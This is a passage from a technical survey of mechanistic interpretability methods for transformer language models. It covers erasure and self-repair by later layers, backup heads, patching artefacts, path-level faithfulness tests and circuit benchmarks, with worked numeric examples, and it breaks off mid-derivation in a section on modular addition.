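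Head loadings mattered in a test where Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow or red. The features on "banana" that fed the answer were fairly generic in both cases, and the difference was explained by the heads that carried them. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched and another set when it did not, and each wrote something different. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads alone changed the answer from yes to no. Looking only at which features fed later ones would have missed this step.

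The scores do not fully explain attention either, because a head's attention weight on one token also depends on its scores for all the others. Kamath and colleagues still had to search for important negative terms by hand.

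## When later layers cancel or replace a head's output

A head with a large direct effect can have a small total effect because later components respond to it. Some remove what the head wrote. Others contribute little while the head is working and more when an experimenter disables it. In both cases the head's indirect effect has the opposite sign to its direct effect, and a correctly calculated score can misrepresent what the head does.

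### Erasure in a four-layer model

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues suggested that transformers might need a way to clear information from the residual stream. A model has far more neurons and head dimensions than the stream has dimensions, so its components must share limited space. Once later layers have used a piece of information, another component could free the space by adding its negative to the stream.

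In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak and colleagues found a head whose output disappears in this way. They studied gelu-4l, a GPT-2-style model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. To measure how much of a vector b is present in a vector a, they used the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

Let b be a head's output. If a is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means the head's whole output is still there, and 0 means nothing is left along b. If a is another component's output, a negative ratio means this component writes in the opposite direction along b.

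They tracked the output of L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero) on 300 random samples of training text. The ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output. The middle half of the values ran from 70% to 113%, so the six heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

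Two components can write opposite vectors without one responding to the other, for example because both respond to the same token. To rule this out, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the value inputs of the layer-2 heads, but not from their query or key inputs. This time 0.91 of the output remained after layer-2 attention. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this connection. The ratio still fell in later layers, so other components probably erase some of the output too.

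### What erasure does to direct logit attribution

The final residual stream contains both a head's output and whatever later components wrote to cancel it. Direct logit attribution (DLA) scores each of them correctly, but reading the head's score alone ignores the cancellation.

Janiak and colleagues measured this on 30 samples of training text, using the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position. For the erasing heads, they scored only the part of the output that came from L0H2 through the values. The scores of L0H2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.702. For each unit that L0H2 appeared to add to the logit difference, the erasing heads removed about 0.61 on average. In an earlier version of the analysis, they scored the erasing heads' whole outputs and found a correlation of only −0.159, probably because those heads also do other things. An analyst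 who compares only the heads' ordinary DLA scores could therefore easily miss the erasure.

They then looked for prompts on which L0H2's score would be misleading. They picked four tokens whose unembedding directions align with the head's output, and wrote a prompt for each that makes the token a natural continuation:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
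| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| a Python class definition that breaks off after "def" | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

L0H2 has a substantial DLA score in favour of the top prediction on all four prompts. Its score barely changed when the researchers replaced the head's input 300 times with unrelated text of the same length. The score therefore cannot reflect any use of the original sentence, even though the head appears to help the model choose "bottom" over "top" on the first prompt. The same replacement drastically changed the scores of the heads that ranked highest on these prompts.

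L0H2 seems to write roughly the same vector for any text, which may encode the token's position. That vector happens to point more towards "bottom" than "top". The researchers chose the tokens to match the vector, so the four prompts show that this error can occur, but not how often.

Measuring DLA against the head's average output, or its output on another prompt, fixes the problem of a constant score. L0H2 would then score close to zero on all four prompts. But this measurement still doesn't account for erasure in general. If a head writes 2 units more towards the answer than average, and later components remove 1.8 of them, its DLA score relative to the average is still 2.

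A falling projection ratio is a warning sign that can be measured in one run of the model. Path patching can then identify which components remove the output. In gelu-4l these components are heads, so an experimenter who measured only the direct and MLP-mediated effects, with later heads frozen, would miss the erasure, which would appear as a negative effect through later heads. Janiak and colleagues recommend using activation patching alongside DLA and testing prompts with different correct answers. A fixed preference for "bottom" helps on some prompts and hurts on others, so its effect tends to average out.

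### Erasure between neighbouring layers

The gelu-4l result concerns one head in one small model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in whole layers of much larger models. They summed each layer's attention and MLP outputs and compared these sums across layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families they tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, and the lowest was −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

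A cosine of −0.2 is very unlikely by chance in Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between independent random vectors of that size has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The later layer also responds to the earlier one. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

The erasure is weaker than in gelu-4l. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. But this figure is an average, so it is a poor guide to any particular head. Patrawala and colleagues also examined how each layer responds to small changes in the previous layer's output, and found that it fully cancels some directions and reinforces a smaller set of others. A head's output could fall in either set, so an analyst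 still has to measure the projection ratio for that head.

The choice of prompt could also matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers counted an average of 12.4 corrections across the layers on newline tokens, but 7.6 on the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation also had high counts, and counts rose with the length of the preceding text. The researchers suggest that layers add several interpretations of an ambiguous token and later layers remove those that do not fit.

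Much of the evidence about DLA comes from GPT-2, which lacks this pattern. DLA scores for heads in early and middle layers may therefore be less reliable in newer models than the GPT-2 results suggest. Later layers could still erase the outputs of individual heads in GPT-2, since this happens in gelu-4l, which has a similar architecture.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Erasure happens while the model runs normally, but other responses appear only after an experimenter disables part of the model. Wang and colleagues disabled the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit and found that other heads, which they called backup name-mover heads, began to copy the correct name.

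*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, by Rushing and Nanda, reports that the backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing disabled, so they are not only replacements, as their label suggests. They also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name-mover heads normally read. Both groups of heads therefore seem to respond to the same signal, which the name-mover heads usually remove before the backup heads can respond. This could partly explain why Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a much larger effect when they restored a name-mover head than when they corrupted it.

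McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured how much the logit of the model's original top prediction changed.

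In most layers and on most prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of their input. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more towards the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers had been reducing support for the answer, and they now reduced it less.

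McGrath and colleagues measured the overall response by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of what the replacement had removed, so a layer with a direct effect of 2 would have a total effect of about 0.6. The response tracked the lost effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

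The source of the response changed with depth. After replacements in earlier layers, later attention layers compensated for much of the loss. By layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers that erased less. Attention in these late layers therefore raised the answer's logit directly and lowered it through the MLP layers. Reporting only the total effect would hide both effects. The experiments removed whole layers, though, so they do not show how the effects divide among individual heads.

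### Telling erasure from backup

Erasure and backup can produce exactly the same direct, indirect and total effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head contributes 2 to the logit difference directly, and a single later component responds to it:

| | Head | Later component | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, original run | 2 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Erasure, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
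| Backup, original run | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Removing the head lowers the logit difference by 0.6 in both models. Path patching also gives the same result for both, a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.4. But the head's role differs. In the erasure model, most of what the head writes never affects the prediction, so calling it an important direct contributor would be misleading. In the backup model, the head supplies all of the logit difference in the original run, even though later layers replace most of that contribution when the head is removed.

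The later component's direct score in the original run helps distinguish erasure from backup. When the experimenter removes the head, a clearly negative score that moves toward zero suggests erasure, while a score near zero that becomes positive suggests backup. Another test is to remove the head and the later component together, which in the table lowers the logit difference by 0.6 with erasure and by 2 with backup.

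Later layers may both cancel a head's output and replace it when the head is removed, as happened with the attention layers in Chinchilla. It is safest to report the head's direct and total effects, along with each later component's direct score before and after the head is removed.

### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda tested whether later components also make up for single heads in ordinary text. For each head, they defined

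self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when they replace the head's output, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the original LayerNorm scale. For example, take a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose replacement has a direct effect of about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The quantity is the same as the head's indirect effect, written as a change in the logit, plus whatever the final LayerNorm contributes.

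"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B, one head at a time, with its output on unrelated text, over a million tokens of the model's training data. For many heads, this changed the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect would predict, and the same was true in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Later components usually made up for only part of the loss, and the amount varied so much between tokens that a head's average is a poor guide to any one prompt. On some tokens they overcompensated, and the correct logit rose. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect did not predict the change in the logit at all.

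Part of this self-repair comes from the final LayerNorm. When removing a head shortens the residual stream vector, LayerNorm scales up what remains. If the scaling factor rises by 2% and the correct token leads another token by 10 logits, the lead grows by 0.2 logits, which matters for heads whose direct effects are mostly around 1 logit or below.

Last-layer heads in a Pythia model provide a clean test because they affect the output only directly. For one such head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. When they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, LayerNorm amplified the rest of the residual stream on 91% of these tokens. This rose to 99% when they used the head's average output and 100% when they used zero. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct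 effect was positive.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure covers only the top 2% of tokens for each head, and they limited the percentage on each token to between 0 and 100 because the raw values were often extreme. With invented values of −300%, 20% and 400%, for example, the average is 40% with or without the limits. If the last value were 4,000%, the raw average would rise to 1,240%, while the limited average would stay at 40%. Rushing and Nanda treat their figure as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate. In places they also describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is different from a share of the direct effect.

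They don't report what share of self-repair MLP neurons account for overall, but they show that a few neurons can account for a lot of it. They ranked the 11,008 neurons of Llama-7B's last MLP layer by self-repair on the tokens where head 8 in layer 30 had its highest direct effects. On more than 40% of those tokens, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The top neurons in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models had generally been writing against the correct token, but in Llama-7B only the top one typically had.

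Two findings make it hard to draw up a fixed list of such neurons. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to repairing one head on more than 16% of the tokens. In each model, roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed slightly, and these changes partly cancelled out, so the combined response of the top few neurons can exceed that of the whole layer.

Holding the final LayerNorm scale fixed removes its share of the self-repair, and replacing a head's output with an average or with its output on other text disturbs the residual stream less than zeroing it. Freezing later components removes the rest of the self-repair, but the experiment then measures the head's direct effect, not the effect of disabling the head. Rushing and Nanda are not very concerned about self-repair in studies that only need to find the important heads. A few heads usually matter far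 more than the others, so they stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. Heads near the threshold for inclusion are a bigger problem, because differences in self-repair can determine which of them a study includes.

### Why models repair themselves

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes this effect. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which rewards redundancy. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates sometimes accidentally break components, which would also reward redundancy.

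Rushing and Nanda favour another idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many layers update the residual stream in ways that tend to reduce the prediction's remaining error. Once an early head has copied the name, later heads have no error to correct, but if an experimenter disables the early head, the error remains and a later head that can also copy the name does so instead. Some heads in GPT-2 Medium fit this hypothesis, because adding a head's own output to its input makes it write less towards the correct token.

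The hypothesis does not cover everything. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction heads and the heads that record the previous token do not seem to have backups. Some of the measured repair comes from LayerNorm, which would amplify the remaining stream whether or not the model had learned to correct errors. Disabling a head can also put the model in a state that no real text produces, so part of the response may have no function.

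### Patching a direction can activate an unused route

Patching can also suggest an MLP route that the model does not use. This can happen when an experimenter patches a single direction in the space of an MLP layer's neurons instead of the whole layer. Experimenters patch directions because one layer may carry several kinds of information and they may want to change only one.

Suppose a head contributes h directly to the logit difference, and h is 1 on some prompts and −1 on others. Neuron p always equals h, but its output affects nothing. Neuron q is 0 on every prompt, although each unit of it would add 2 to the logit difference:

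logit difference = h + 0·p + 2q

The head acts only directly. The experimenter takes a prompt with h = 1 and patches in neuron activations from a prompt with h = −1. Patching only the direction in which p and q increase together changes their average from 0.5 to −0.5 and keeps the difference p − q at 1, so p = 0 and q = −1.

| Patch | h | p | q | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
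| Both neurons | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the shared direction | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Patching the direction reverses the prediction, just as it would if the layer carried the head's signal. The direction combines a neuron that varies but has no effect with one that has an effect but never varies. The patch gives q a value it does not take on any real prompt.

One case of this occurs in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, where the S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Researchers used gradient descent to search for directions that reverse the model's answer when patched between prompts with different name orders. They first found one in the residual stream after layer 8 that reversed about 80% of the answers, mostly through the name-mover and backup heads. They then searched the neurons of MLP layer 8, which sits between the S-inhibition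 heads and the name-mover heads but is not part of the known circuit.

The search found a direction there too. Patching that direction lowered the logit difference by about 1.3, whereas patching the whole layer raised the difference by about 0.4. Roughly half of the direction, by squared length, lay in a part of neuron space that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, like p in the example. Removing this part made the effect 3.3 times smaller. When the researchers repeated the search on an MLP with random weights, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding a direction was therefore not evidence that MLP layer 8 had learned to carry the signal.

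Whether this is an "illusion" is debatable, because the patch does cause the measured effect. The case against the direction also depends on which units count as natural. For example, if one neuron in a layer adds h to the logit difference and another subtracts h, patching the whole layer does nothing, but patching one neuron has a large effect. Most analysts would accept that neuron as a real part of the mechanism, yet rotating the axes turns this example into the earlier one. Similarly, if MLP layer 8 and the S-inhibition heads were treated as a single component, the patched output would no longer look unusual for that component.

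A direction is also not suspect merely because part of it has no effect. In the first example, patching h and p together would change a neuron that does nothing, but every resulting value would match its value on a real prompt. A better warning sign is that the patch pushes activations outside their normal range. Other useful checks are patching the whole layer, rerunning the search with random weights, and tracing which later components respond. Replacing a head's complete output avoids most of the risk, because no search has selected a direction for its effect on the answer.

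### When vocabulary projection shows only a side effect

Multiplying a component's output by the unembedding always produces a ranking of tokens, even if the component never influences the prediction directly. Suppose a head writes a vector that activates a neuron, and the neuron adds 6 to the logit of "State". The same vector overlaps slightly with the unembedding direction of "Church" and adds 0.4 to its logit. Multiplying the head's output by the unembedding would rank "Church" first. That score correctly measures the head's direct effect, but the head mainly promotes "State" through the neuron.

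This kind of projection is a standard tool, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends it for finding what information a head adds to the residual stream. The main limitation it gives is that the projection assumes intermediate states use the same vector space as the output vocabulary. The "Church" example shows a separate problem, which remains even when the spaces match. *PatchLens* (2026) comes closer to this problem when it warns that, with the logit lens, a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the last layer, and information that later layers rely on may not appear among the top tokens at all.

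Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, interpret each output according to where it goes. They translate small trained transformers into short programs and remove every connection the model can do without. If an MLP's output feeds the unembedding, they project it onto the vocabulary. If it feeds the queries or keys of a later head, they check which query-key pairs produce high attention scores. They present this as a version of the logit lens that also accounts for effects through later components.

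One of their programs shows why it matters where a head's output goes. It describes a two-layer model, with one head per layer, that copies a list of distinct numbers. The second head is an induction head, and the first supplies its keys. In the program, only the induction head's output feeds the logits, so listing the tokens that the first head promotes would not explain that head's function.

*DV-Lens* (2026) takes a more general approach to the weights of attention and MLP layers. For a weight vector w that a component writes to the stream, the ordinary projection is W_U w. DV-Lens instead calculates

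W_U J w

where J is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the component's output alters the vector that enters the unembedding. Leaving out the final LayerNorm, J is the identity matrix plus a term for everything that passes through later components. The ordinary projection keeps only the identity part, which corresponds to the direct route.

DV-Lens averages this readout over a set of prompts, so a component that promotes different tokens in different contexts may get a weak or mixed result. Like attribution patching, it also relies on derivatives, which can miss a neuron that is currently off. Because J combines all the routes, the result does not show whether an effect is direct or passes through MLP layers. Comparing W_U w with W_U J w on the same prompt can still reveal when the direct readout is misleading. If the two rank very different tokens at the top, the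 next step is to freeze the later heads and MLP layers separately to find out which causes the difference.

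## Testing a claim about pathways as a whole

A claim such as "this head acts through the MLP layers" implies that the head's other routes to the logits hardly matter, so it is a claim about every route. Path patching can show that the MLP route has a large effect, but that result doesn't test whether the other routes matter. Scoring each route separately isn't enough either, because those scores don't predict what happens when many routes change at once.

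*Circuit Condensation* (2026), for example, trained language models to concentrate a behaviour in a small circuit, meaning a set of components and the connections between them. On Mary-and-John sentences, cutting the whole circuit reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. Yet only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut one at a time.

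A better test is to feed counterfactual input to all the supposedly unimportant routes together and see how much of the behaviour survives.

### Giving each path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set up this test by rewriting the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take a one-layer model with one head, and leave out LayerNorm. Its final residual stream is

MLP(x + head(x)) + head(x) + x

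The input x appears four times, once for each path. Numbering the copies gives

MLP(x₁ + head(x₂)) + head(x₃) + x₄

If all four copies are the same, the computation matches the original model's. To test whether the head acts only through the MLP, the experimenter puts the counterfactual prompt into x₃ and the original prompt into the rest. To test whether it acts only directly, the experimenter changes x₂ instead. Testing the stronger claim that the MLP needs only the head's output would require changing x₁ as well as x₃.

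Let G(x) be the original model's output, and let G_H(x, x′) be its output when the important paths receive the original prompt x and all the others receive the counterfactual prompt x′. The average unexplained effect of a hypothesis H is

AUE(H) = average of δ(G(x), G_H(x, x′))

where δ measures how far apart two outputs are, for example the absolute difference in loss. The average total effect, ATE, is the same quantity when every path receives x′. The proportion explained is then

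(1 − AUE / ATE) × 100%

A hypothesis that includes every path scores 100% by definition. A bad one can score below zero, because changing some paths can disturb the output more than changing all of them.

In the earlier one-neuron model with e = 1, the head had a total effect of 6, of which 2 was direct and 4 passed through the neuron. The claim that the head acts only through the neuron therefore explains 4 of the 6 units and scores 67%, while the claim that it acts only directly explains 2 and scores 33%.

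The AUE takes the absolute difference in loss on each prompt before averaging, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. If the patched model's loss is 2 too high on one prompt and 2 too low on another, the average losses match, but the AUE is 2.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use the same counterfactual prompt for all the unimportant paths. Suppose a head writes something that a later component erases. Changing only the head's direct path to the output, or only its path through the later component, would disturb the output. If both paths use the same new prompt, the later component erases the new value too, so the test can correctly treat the pair as unimportant on those prompts.

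### The induction-head test

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to the standard account of induction heads, in which these heads rely on a first-layer head that records the previous token. They used a model with two attention-only layers of eight heads each.

They measured the change in loss on each of the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts. Giving counterfactual input to every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, which they set as 0% explained. They then tested a simple hypothesis for each of the induction heads' inputs:

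- The values depend only on the token at the attended position, which reaches the induction head without passing through a first-layer head.
- The queries depend in the same way only on the current token.
- The keys depend only on the first-layer head that records the previous token.

| Version | Values | Queries | Keys | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypotheses | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
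| After the first refinement | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

Each separate test simplified one input and left the other two intact. The joint test simplified all three, so their errors combined. Disrupting the two heads completely changed the loss by 0.70 per token. The joint test recovered only 28.2% of that, so the patched model's loss was still off by about 0.50 per token.

The first refinement came from the attention patterns. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they pass on a transformed copy of the token at that position. The induction heads could have learned to use this copy as well as the original. Allowing these paths helped a lot with the values and queries, but hardly at all with the keys.

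The researchers then let the keys and queries use the last three tokens, since some first-layer heads attend to more than one recent token. This raised the joint score to 55.2%. They looked at individual texts to find what was still missing. In a text containing "Newport Folk", the original model predicted "Folk" after the next "Newport", as an induction head would. But one of the two heads also seemed to make words such as "Newport" more likely simply because they had appeared before. Adding the paths needed for this second behaviour raised the score to 73.5%.

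The standard account described something real in this model, and each part of it looked reasonable when tested alone, but it left out most of the two heads' effect on ordinary text. A claim that a head works through a particular MLP neuron could fail in the same way, even if the head feeds the neuron and the neuron raises the right logit. The later improvements also need some caution, because adding paths moves a hypothesis closer to one that includes every path. They are informative here because each added group of paths corresponds to a specific behaviour.

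### When two opposite claims both pass

A high proportion explained shows that the chosen paths are sufficient for the behaviour, but other paths may also be sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a vote among identical voters, where any majority determines the result and the remaining voters appear not to matter.

This is a particular problem when comparing the direct and MLP routes by loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head adds 6 to the logit difference directly and another 6 through MLP layers, and that only two tokens have any real probability. The loss is almost zero with both routes, 0.0025 with either one alone, and 0.69 with neither. Measured by loss, the claim that the head acts only through the MLP layers explains 99.6% of the effect, and so does the claim that it acts only directly. Measured by logit difference, each explains 50%. Testing the opposite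 claim as well as the preferred one, and scoring both by logit difference, would reveal the problem.

The paths that stay intact also limit what a result can show. For prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads explained 72.8% of the effect, and eight explained 98.0%. They counted all MLP layers as important throughout, so the heads could still act through them. Eight heads are therefore nearly enough for this behaviour when the MLP layers can respond to them, but the result does not show whether those heads write the answer directly.

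### Isolating one complete path

If a hypothesis fails, the next step is to find the paths it missed. Many automated methods score connections between pairs of components, but one connection can belong to many paths. *IPE* ("Isolating Path Effects"; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the effect of one complete path from the input to the logits.

They do this by passing only the change in each component's output to the next component on the path. For a path through components a, b and c, the changes are

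Δ_a = f_a(x_a′) − f_a(x_a)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

where x_a, x_b and x_c are the components' full inputs in the original run, and x_a′ is the counterfactual input to a. Only Δ_c goes into the final residual stream. To remove the path instead of replacing its input, the experimenter sets Δ_a to −f_a(x_a). The result is the same as changing one copy of the input in the rewritten network, but without having to build that network.

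Edge patching changes what one component sends to another and lets the receiver's new output affect everything downstream. In the earlier toy model with a later head, the logit difference is h + g + 2·ReLU(h + g + e − 1), where g is the later head's output and always equals h/2. With e = 1, using edge patching to change h from 2 to 0 only in the later head's input lowers the logit difference by 3. IPE separates this into 1 for the path from the later head straight to the logits and 2 for the path from the later head through the neuron.

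Isolated path effects still don't have to sum to the effect of changing all the paths together. With e = 0, the four paths from the first head have effects of 2, 1, 4 and 2, which sum to 9, but changing them together lowers the logit difference by only 7. This is because the neuron's output reaches zero before the neuron has lost all the input removed across the separate measurements. IPE is therefore useful for finding candidate paths, but the experimenter still has to test them together.

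There are too many paths to measure all of them, so Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend only those partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that a longer path contributes no more than the partial path it extends. The search could therefore miss paths whose effects cancel. If a late MLP layer receives one input that adds 2 to the logit difference and another that subtracts 2, the layer may look unimportant and the search would stop there.

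On the Mary-and-John task, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in GPT-2 small's known circuit but only 47.6% of the connections.

### What the benchmark scores mean

Brunello and colleagues compared IPE with other methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. The benchmark keeps a chosen circuit C, replaces everything else with its values from a counterfactual prompt, and calculates

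f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. This ratio, the circuit's faithfulness, is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the full model.

The benchmark calculates faithfulness for circuits of different sizes, starting at 0.1% of the connections, so that its scores don't depend on one size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

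| Method | GPT-2 small, names: CPR | CMD | Qwen-2.5, names: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| IPE with counterfactual input | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| IPE with paths removed | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Random circuits | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

A CPR of 2.24 means that, on average, the circuits favoured the correct name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. This can happen if a circuit leaves out components that weaken the model's preference for that name. CPR is therefore a poor measure of whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and CMD is more relevant to a claim about pathways. The two scores must come from different selections of connections, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.24 would have a CMD of at least 1.24.

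On GPT-2, IPE nearly matched edge patching. On Qwen-2.5, it did little better than random, which Brunello and colleagues attribute to the larger number of layers and a search that covered too few connections. The benchmark accepts scores for connections rather than paths, so they added up the scores of all paths that use each connection. Adding them up discards the information about individual paths that IPE was designed to provide, so the comparison does not show how accurately IPE measures a single path.

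Other methods have since scored higher. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average of four scoring methods reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 and 1.88 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task.

### Models with a known mechanism

A wrong explanation can still have high faithfulness, so researchers also test their methods on models they built to use a known mechanism. The simplest of these models are compiled with Tracr, but their weights are mostly zero, and they rarely contain the interactions that make trained models difficult to interpret.

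Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped a component's value between two inputs and required the output to change as the circuit predicts. Components outside the circuit could still contribute to the output, so the researchers also swapped those components' values and penalised any change in the output. These components can still add a constant, so replacing them with zero might make them wrongly appear important.

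When a model's circuit is known, researchers can check whether a method ranks the circuit's connections above the others. The usual score, AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. Mueller and colleagues included one model with a known circuit, trained on the Mary-and-John task. Edge patching scored 0.28 on it, below the 0.44 of their random baseline, while several faster gradient approximations scored between 0.71 and 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran edge patching on too few examples, and that measuring each connection separately may not predict the effect of removing many.

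Tan, Maynard and colleagues (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026) trained a neural network to recognise true connections from examples in other models. On 16 held-out cases, its median AUROC was 0.946. A version that could not pass information between neighbouring connections scored 0.926, so looking at connections together helped a little. The result covers only models with built-in circuits, and the researchers know of no established way to obtain a unique, correct circuit for an ordinary trained transformer.

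One compromise is to train a behaviour into a known part of a real model. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) fine-tunes a model through small added modules, and lets the training examples for one behaviour update only a reserved set of units in each module. A correct circuit for that behaviour should then lie within the reserved units. The method can't verify which of those units produce the behaviour. Even the full set may fail a sufficiency test, because some reserved units may suppress the behaviour when the modules' other units are switched off.

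### How the score depends on the replacement

The result of a pathway test also depends on how the experimenter disables the other paths. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the Mary-and-John circuit, which had recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the original study. They varied whether they replaced whole components or only connections, whether they used averages or values from another prompt, and whether they replaced values at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

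The version closest to the original claim, which specified both connections and token positions, had a median score well above 100%. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Such extremes can arise when the full model's logit difference between the names is close to zero. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit scores 10,000%.

A small Tracr model shows why even the "true" circuit can depend on the kind of replacement used. The model calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input of a given length. The connection seems unnecessary if its value is replaced with the value from another input of the same length, because nothing changes, but essential if its value is replaced with zero, because that destroys the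 position information. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

If the head sends the MLP layers a constant signal, a claim about the MLP route can depend on the choice of replacement in the same way.

Later work has found the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* measured its circuits with values from counterfactual prompts, then with averages. With averages, the accuracy of its circuits on a task about completing Python documentation fell to 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied transformers with mostly zero weights and found that good scores were easier to get with values from other prompts, but that averages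 gave much more complete circuits.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks for each circuit because changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of methods. It also helps to compare a circuit with random ones of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit beat all 100. This control can show that the chosen connections are better than chance, but a hypothesis that explains only 28% of an effect could also pass it.

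## Small models in which heads act mainly through MLP layers

Some of the clearest examples of heads that work through MLP layers come from arithmetic. Because the correct answer is a known function of the input, an analyst can work out whether the heads could have produced it without the MLP neurons, as well as measure whether they did.

### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The model reads a, b and an equals sign, and predicts the answer at the equals sign. It has four heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no LayerNorm. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model memorised those pairs early on, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to learn a method that works on the rest.

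The method treats each number as an angle. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
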